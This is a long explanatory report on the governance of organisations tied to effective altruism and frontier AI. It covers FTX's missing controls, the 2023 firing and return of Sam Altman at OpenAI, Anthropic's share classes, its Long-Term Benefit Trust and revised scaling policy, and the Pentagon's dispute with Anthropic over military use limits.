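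The evidence for blaming missing controls is stronger, because Bankman-Fried owned some businesses that had them. Japanese law required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and FTX's Japanese customers could start withdrawing their money in February 2023, long before most others got anything. LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, was subject to similar federal rules, and it stayed solvent and out of the bankruptcy. The owner and his beliefs were the same, so the difference must have come mostly from the rules and the people who enforced them.

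Companies with formal controls can also misuse customers' money. The futures broker MF Global, led by the former Goldman Sachs head and New Jersey governor Jon Corzine, had a board, a chief risk officer and a regulator. In 2011, after betting on European government bonds, it still used customers' money to meet cash shortages, and about $1.6 billion went missing. Most of the misuse took place in the company's last days, whereas Alameda had been able to draw on FTX customers' deposits for years.

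The lack of financial controls, which was largely Bankman-Fried's own doing, therefore best explains how he could take so much for so long. His beliefs probably contributed to the size of his bets. They may also have kept him from wanting controls, because a founder who is certain he knows the best use of money has little patience for people whose job is to check his decisions.

### Political donations and the Anthropic shares

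FTX's money also gave Bankman-Fried access to politicians. Prosecutors said he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for donations before the 2022 elections. Singh testified that he had signed blank checks that helped hide the source. Donations in Singh's name went mainly to Democrats, and other donations in the name of the FTX executive Ryan Salame went to Republicans. Bankman-Fried wanted friendlier crypto regulation and more spending on preventing pandemics. Pandemic prevention is a common EA priority with a plausible security benefit, but hiding the source of donations keeps voters and officials from judging whose interests a policy serves, whatever the donor's philosophy.

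Bankman-Fried's companies also invested $500 million in Anthropic, mostly in 2022, and their non-voting shares amounted to about 8% of the company by the time they were sold. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough red flags to deny Bankman-Fried voting shares and keep him off the board. This was a sensible precaution, although Anthropic still accepted the investment.

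The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors, at $30 each:

| Sale | Amount | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $884 million | A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund (about $500 million); the trading firm Jane Street (about $100 million) |
| Around June 2024 | About $450 million | The venture capital firm G Squared ($135 million) |

The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but the largest block went to Mubadala, a fund owned by another foreign government. Mubadala gained a financial interest but no vote. If Anthropic had given Bankman-Fried ordinary voting shares, his fraud could have led to influence over a frontier AI company being auctioned in bankruptcy.

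## What the removal of Sam Altman from OpenAI shows

Unlike FTX, OpenAI had an independent board with clear legal power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the directors fired him on November 17, 2023. Within five days he was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Two of the four had EA ties, so some people call the episode an EA coup.

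### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, but it capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit's board in control. Any profit above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft, the largest investor, held a minority stake and had no seat on the board. The directors had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' interests. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that surpasses people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

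OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by signing a document, without a meeting or warning. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority was five. Three members left during the year, which reduced the majority to four.

| Director | Main position | Documented EA tie | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | None known | Yes |
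| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None known, though he sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director of a Georgetown University research center | Past employment at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the center | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Former trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | None known | No |
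| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None known | No |

Open Philanthropy itself no longer had a representative, since Karnofsky had left the board in 2021.

### Five days in November

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed the decision on Thursday, November 16. They told Altman on a video call the next day and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft's executives learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair, resigned within hours, as did several senior researchers.

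By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many staff therefore stood to lose a large payout if the company collapsed.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The directors instead chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages that night. When he asked how things were going, she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

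On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. That day 745 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

The directors gave in on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

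### What the directors held against Altman

Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons became public in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and now runs a competitor. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury found on May 18, 2026 that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and that Musk said he would appeal. So no court has decided whether Altman misled his board, but several people involved have described the events under oath.

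Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. She described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her examples included the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors learned about from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Others concerned the Deployment Safety Board, where OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed risky models before release. She testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval (Local News Matters, 2026). GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without a review, and Altman told the directors it didn't need one.

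McCauley similarly testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Shivon Zilis, who left the board months before the vote, also had doubts about Altman's candor, though she considered him a friend. One of her examples was a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. She found the deal "super out of left field". But both men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on it, so it is a poor example of deception. Zilis has no known EA tie, but she has four children with Musk, so she is hardly a neutral witness.

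Altman denied the accusations. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

### The memo and the law firm's review

The directors also had evidence from two of Altman's most senior colleagues. Sutskever sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever says in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, that D'Angelo had probably asked him for the memo. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

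Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever believed her without checking. According to the memo, for example, Altman had lied to Murati about what a company lawyer thought of the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked the lawyer, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

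According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. If she is right, his statement about a safety procedure was false, though he may have believed it. She also described her concerns as "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her.

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation that Altman had agreed to (OpenAI, 2023). The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

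The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does not settle whether the board was right to remove him, because directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust even if nothing he has done forces them to. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so a harsher finding would have reopened the crisis they were there to end. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But OpenAI never released a full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

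WilmerHale also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with Toner's testimony if she objected mainly to what Altman told the board about the safety reviews. A director can believe that GPT-4 Turbo was harmless and still want a true answer about whether anyone had checked it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

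The directors were probably still concerned about AGI. During the weekend, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". This was her summary of their position, written during a crisis, but it suggests that they found his alleged dishonesty more alarming because of what he might one day control.

### The claim of an EA coup

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pursued something close to the coup theory when she questioned Sutskever. She asked about Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, then about Karnofsky and his connection to Anthropic through his marriage. She also asked about a paper on AI safety that Toner had co-written in October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Altman had complained to Toner about the paper, and Sutskever said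 he had at one point supported removing her from the board. Toner therefore had a personal reason to want Altman gone, apart from her beliefs about AI.

The best evidence for the theory is the merger talks with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it and sounded excited, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but none of the other directors opposed it, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. A merger would have put two of the leading AI companies under people with EA ties.

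But these talks took place after the vote, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company. The directors reportedly also offered jobs to Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, neither of whom has a known EA tie. If they had fired Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would probably have resolved the practical obstacles first.

The vote is hard to explain as an EA plot. Toner and McCauley held two of the six board seats and could not remove Altman without the votes of both Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Murati, who supplied most of his evidence, has no known EA tie either. D'Angelo, who probably requested the memo, kept his seat after Altman returned.

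The movement's ideas may have had more effect on how the directors behaved under pressure. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied, Sutskever recalls, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. A person who fears a catastrophe from AI may find it easier to say this. But the principle also follows from OpenAI's structure, because a nonprofit's directors are supposed to value its purpose above the survival of its business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would have been right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them.

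### Why the directors lost

The directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had rushed, had given key stakeholders no notice, and had not made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

The directors also appointed an interim chief executive, Murati, who would not defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, without realizing "that she was the wind". Secrecy had kept Altman from organizing against the directors in advance, but it also meant that the staff heard a vague accusation without evidence.

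Another explanation is that no board could have supervised Altman. If the testimony is accurate, this explanation has some merit, because directors can't judge a risk that nobody tells them about. It helps explain why the board removed him, but not why a lawful decision lasted only five days.

Although the employees and Microsoft had no votes on the board, they could reverse its decision because they could take away almost everything that made OpenAI valuable. Quitting would normally have cost employees their salaries and perhaps very valuable shares. Microsoft removed much of that cost by offering them jobs under Altman at a company with plenty of computing power. Each new signature on the letter made staying less attractive. If everyone who signed had left, the directors would still have had full legal control of OpenAI, but only 25 employees would have remained.

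The board therefore failed mainly because it had legal power but lacked the practical power to use it, and the directors' haste made the failure worse. A more careful board might have briefed Microsoft, published its evidence and found a successor who would stand by the decision. That could have divided the staff, but they would still have had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at $86 billion. Board seats gave two people with EA ties much less power than critics of the movement tend to assume, and less than Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it made its 2017 grant.

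### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must legally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held 27%, according to California Insider. New investment has since reduced both stakes somewhat. The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. But Taylor chairs both boards, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves.

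Critics also say the nonprofit gave up too much. Schizer testified that in both the restructuring and a 2023 deal with Microsoft, the nonprofit had handed over significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

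He has a point about the caps on investors' returns, which the restructuring abolished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caps had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's value and the nonprofit to the rest:

| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
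| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares unless OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which might happen if the company builds AGI. The caps existed for that case. The Foundation has a right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover part of the difference.

Musk wanted the court to undo the conversion. One question at trial was whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by ending the nonprofit board's sole control of the business (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was about timing and did not answer that question. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company needed the money to compete with Google DeepMind. Sutskever, whose stake is worth about $7 billion, told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure".

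Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with AI safety. The three directors OpenAI added in March 2024 had held senior posts at the Gates Foundation, Sony and Instacart. Directors like these would probably handle a dismissal more competently than the 2023 board did, but they may be less likely to see a skipped safety review as grounds for one. If they voted to remove Altman, the employees and Microsoft could again threaten to leave, and by the time of the trial investors valued the company at $852 billion, about ten times its 2023 valuation.

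## Who controls Anthropic and what has happened to its safety commitments

OpenAI's directors had full legal control in 2023 and still lost to employees and an investor who had no votes on the board. Anthropic splits formal power among three groups. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors, the founders control almost every other shareholder vote, and employees vote separately on a few matters. Much of this was private until October 26, 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop building more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, so it matters a good deal who could overrule the founders.

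### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
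| A | Public investors, founders and others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the directors whom the trust does not choose. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake in the company at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares. Their contracts to supply and finance computing power give them some leverage, though Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to press Anthropic.

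Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Extra votes for founders are new at Anthropic, however, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and its leaders wanted them as protection against pressure from outside shareholders. The trust is unusual, because few companies let people with no money at stake choose most of the board.

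### Electing directors

The trust elects directors to four of the board's seven seats. One of those four needs an additional approval, so the trustees can choose only three on their own.

The general vote fills the other three seats. The founders' company wins these elections even if every other shareholder votes against it. The company's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, the co-founder who has called himself an effective altruist, is not a member. A majority of the members decides how to cast the Class F votes, so four of the seven can fill all three seats. If no majority agrees, the votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, so the public in effect decides.

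*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the listing, common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and outside investors with preferred shares elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share now controls all three seats.

By early October 2026, the trust's appointees had outnumbered Anthropic's other directors for only about a month. The trust gained the right to its fourth seat in February and filled it in April with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops reported in early October that the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

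Accounts of what else the trust can do differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that it can block important decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing, which came out four days later, states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Under the charter that loops examined, the company had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected would have to work through the directors.

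If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous, they could advise the directors to stop its release. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected. The new majority could order a delay or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but it could not remove him from the board, because the founders' share controls his seat. This process might work for a danger that builds over months, but it would be slow if the release were a week away.

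### Overruling the trust

The trust's designers intended from the start that shareholders could overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes a safeguard against the trustees that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

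*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, focused on this provision. A trust that shareholders can easily rewrite does not constrain them, and outsiders did not know how large a majority shareholders would need to rewrite it. The agreement was still private in October 2026, when loops called for the company to publish it. Anthropic published it 19 days later as an exhibit to its filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists it among 33 exhibits, along with the founders' agreement.

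Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can now overrule the trust, but only if the employees join them, which makes the employees a real check. But employees who go to work for a competitor, even in protest, lose their Class E shares and the vote that comes with them. Those who stay usually own Anthropic stock, and would lose money if the trustees delayed a profitable model.

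Anthropic's employees could side with the founders by voting, while OpenAI's employees had no votes and so had to threaten to resign. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI, so they might instead support trustees who had good evidence of danger. The trustees would need to explain their reasons to win that support, and OpenAI's directors failed to explain theirs.

### Founders who leave or give away their shares

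The Class F share disappears if the number of founders still at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave for that to happen. If only three remained, any two who agreed would control 50.1% of the general vote.

After that, Class A shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four, so public investors would gain influence but not control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors in any year. The trust's share never expires, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders are gone.

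Even if the trust lost its share, Anthropic would remain a public benefit corporation, but its duty to the public is hard to enforce. Delaware law allows shareholders, but not members of the public harmed by the company, to sue over it.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity in the company, but together they would still have 50.1% of the general vote. A founder with about 240 million shares would keep 48 million, and the founders' combined stake would fall from roughly a tenth of the company to about 2%. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that the charities cannot withdraw.

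Investors usually dislike this arrangement because someone with most of the votes but only 2% of the shares bears just 2% of the losses from a bad decision. At Anthropic, this is partly intentional. Founders who gain little from another dollar of profit can more easily turn down dangerous business. They also lose little by ignoring everyone else. In the filing, Anthropic justifies their control by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

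### How the trustees have changed

The trust started in 2023 with five trustees, all of whom had some tie to effective altruism. Nine people have now served:

| Trustee | Term | Main background | Documented EA tie | Security background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Clinton Health Access Initiative | Past employment at GiveWell | None known |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | RAND | Founded a research center that Open Philanthropy funded | Led an intelligence research agency |
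| Kanika Bahl | 2023; left before October 2026 | Evidence Action, a global health charity | Her charity received money through GiveWell | None known |
| Paul Christiano | 2023–2024 | AI alignment research | Advised Open Philanthropy | None known |
| Zach Robinson | 2023; left before October 2026 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Runs the organization | None known |
| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy grants to his think tank | Advised Senator John McCain |
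| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026; left before October | California Supreme Court; Carnegie Endowment | None known | International affairs |
| Ben Bernanke | Since June 2026 | Federal Reserve | None known | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Harvard physics | None known | JASON, which advises the government on security |

By October 2026, four trustees remained and one seat was vacant. Only Shah had a personal tie to effective altruism, while two of the four had advised on national security. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company respond to AI's effects on workers and economies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the trust.

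The trust has also lost its specialist in AI safety. Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, left in 2024, and none of the four current trustees made a career in that field. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board's safety and risk committee also lacks an AI safety specialist. Its members are Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both have managed large organizations, but they would depend on Anthropic's employees to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

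Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but it gives the founders time to object in private. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, so a trustee who upset colleagues might not be reappointed.

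The departure of effective altruist trustees since 2023 should ease the fears of critics who thought the movement controlled Anthropic through the trust, and worry anyone who relied on those trustees to keep the company cautious. But it cannot explain the company's weaker safety promises, because Holden Karnofsky, who has the strongest EA ties of anyone at Anthropic, led the rewriting of its main safety policy.

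### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards were in place.

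A later version of the promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the government to act. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied the stricter third level, the company also narrowed that level's security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

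On February 24, 2026, the company published a third version, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now promises to delay development only if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If it is not clearly ahead, it promises safety efforts that match or exceed those of its competitors. Roughly, the two policies compare as follows:

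| | Safeguards fall short of the danger | Safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Old: pause. New: delay | Continue |
| Rivals are level or ahead | Old: pause, with an exception. New: continue, at least matching rivals' safeguards | Continue |

The revision changes only one of the four cases, but it is the one Anthropic is most likely to face. Several companies, some of them Chinese, now release models of similar ability within months of each other.

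Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if the most careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may be less safe. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023, and that the highest levels probably required more security than any single company could provide. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

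In exchange, the company promised more disclosure. It now publishes a safety roadmap with goals that outsiders can check, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. A frank risk report might persuade a government to act, whereas a promise to pause protects nobody if the company never pauses. The old promise also arguably tempted the company to interpret its test results generously, since a strict reading could have shut down its research.

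The most serious objection is that the old promise was valuable because it would apply even when stopping would hurt the company. A company with a long lead loses little by waiting, so a promise to wait only then is a much weaker commitment. If every company adopted the same rule, all of them would continue whenever the race was close, however dangerous the models were. Anthropic's own leaders also judge both whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant.

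Chris Painter of the evaluator METR saw an early draft and welcomed the emphasis on disclosure. But he warned *Time* of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds, however crude, were meant to set off that alarm.

Anthropic's later stock market filing supports the objectors. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to rivals if this failed. Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but the rest of Amodei's proposals for slowing down depend on the whole industry joining in. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The filing may understate that willingness because it is written for investors, but it is still a legal document that describes what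 the company expects to do.

### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, of "quietly" weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that serve its interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose what they see as a reckless power grab for supposedly good ends.

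The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for work on contracts and control. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out two less likely signatories, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, who want development to stop, also signed.

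These people could not agree on a remedy. Verdon would presumably object if Anthropic shut down, and Elmore if it released everything. Some also have commercial interests. Hugging Face distributes openly available models, which stricter rules might limit, and the signatory Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of many different people, but weak evidence that it is more dangerous than its rivals. The signatories acknowledge that the rivals are racing too, and say they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company.

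The first accusation fits the company's own account of its plans. The second is half right, because Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it announced the February change and discussed it with the press. The word "quietly" better describes the May 2025 revision. Whether the third is accurate depends on the bill. Anthropic backed California's safety law but later circulated a draft that would have overridden some state rules.

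Dario Amodei had answered most of these charges in October, when he argued that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) makes a broader case, covering the company's progress on five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and the report closes with comments from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish a report every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires, but the company still chooses the goals and assesses its own progress.

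### Failure, weak safeguard or reasonable revision

The February change was a defensible revision with a serious flaw. Anthropic was probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little in a close race, and its old policy already allowed for that. But the change replaced a fixed rule with two judgments, whether Anthropic leads and how large the risk is, and gave both to the people who want to continue. An outside body could make those judgments, even if the company kept the final decision.

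The trust is a weak and so far untested safeguard. No public record shows the trustees opposing the founders on anything important. This could mean that the founders have behaved well, that the trustees persuaded them privately, or that the trustees don't try. The months without a fourth director suggest that the trustees were not eager to use their power, although finding a suitable person may take a long time.

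Calling this a governance failure would require evidence that the safeguards should have worked and didn't. The board had to consult the trust before changing the scaling policy, and the trust had chosen only three of the six directors serving in February. The system worked as designed if the trustees examined the reasons for the change and agreed, whatever one thinks of the result, but it failed if they objected and the board went ahead, or if they never received the evidence they needed. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the trust's advice.

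Anthropic's later conduct will also help distinguish between the explanations. A company that had made a reasonable revision would sometimes accept costly delays under the new rules. Anthropic did delay the general release of Mythos, though not its development, for about four months that spring, when by its own account it was ahead. A harder case would be an unfavorable outside review of a risk report while a competitor was about to overtake Anthropic. If the trustees then asked for a delay, the founders would have to accept it or ask the employees to help overrule the trustees.

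## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

The Pentagon, rather than the company's trustees, has so far posed the strongest outside challenge to Anthropic's leaders. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk over its two limits on military use, the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. A judge in California ruled that the government had punished the company for its public statements. An appeals court in Washington ruled that what a supplier does with its product can make it a security risk, regardless of its motives.

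### From negotiation to exclusion

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for military work had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and strikes a target on its own.

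In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

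Dario Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first objection is partly technical, so better models and more testing could remove it. The second concerns whether the law protects Americans well enough. Congress normally settles such questions, so Hegseth's complaint applies better to this objection.

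Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat treated Claude as essential, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

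Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

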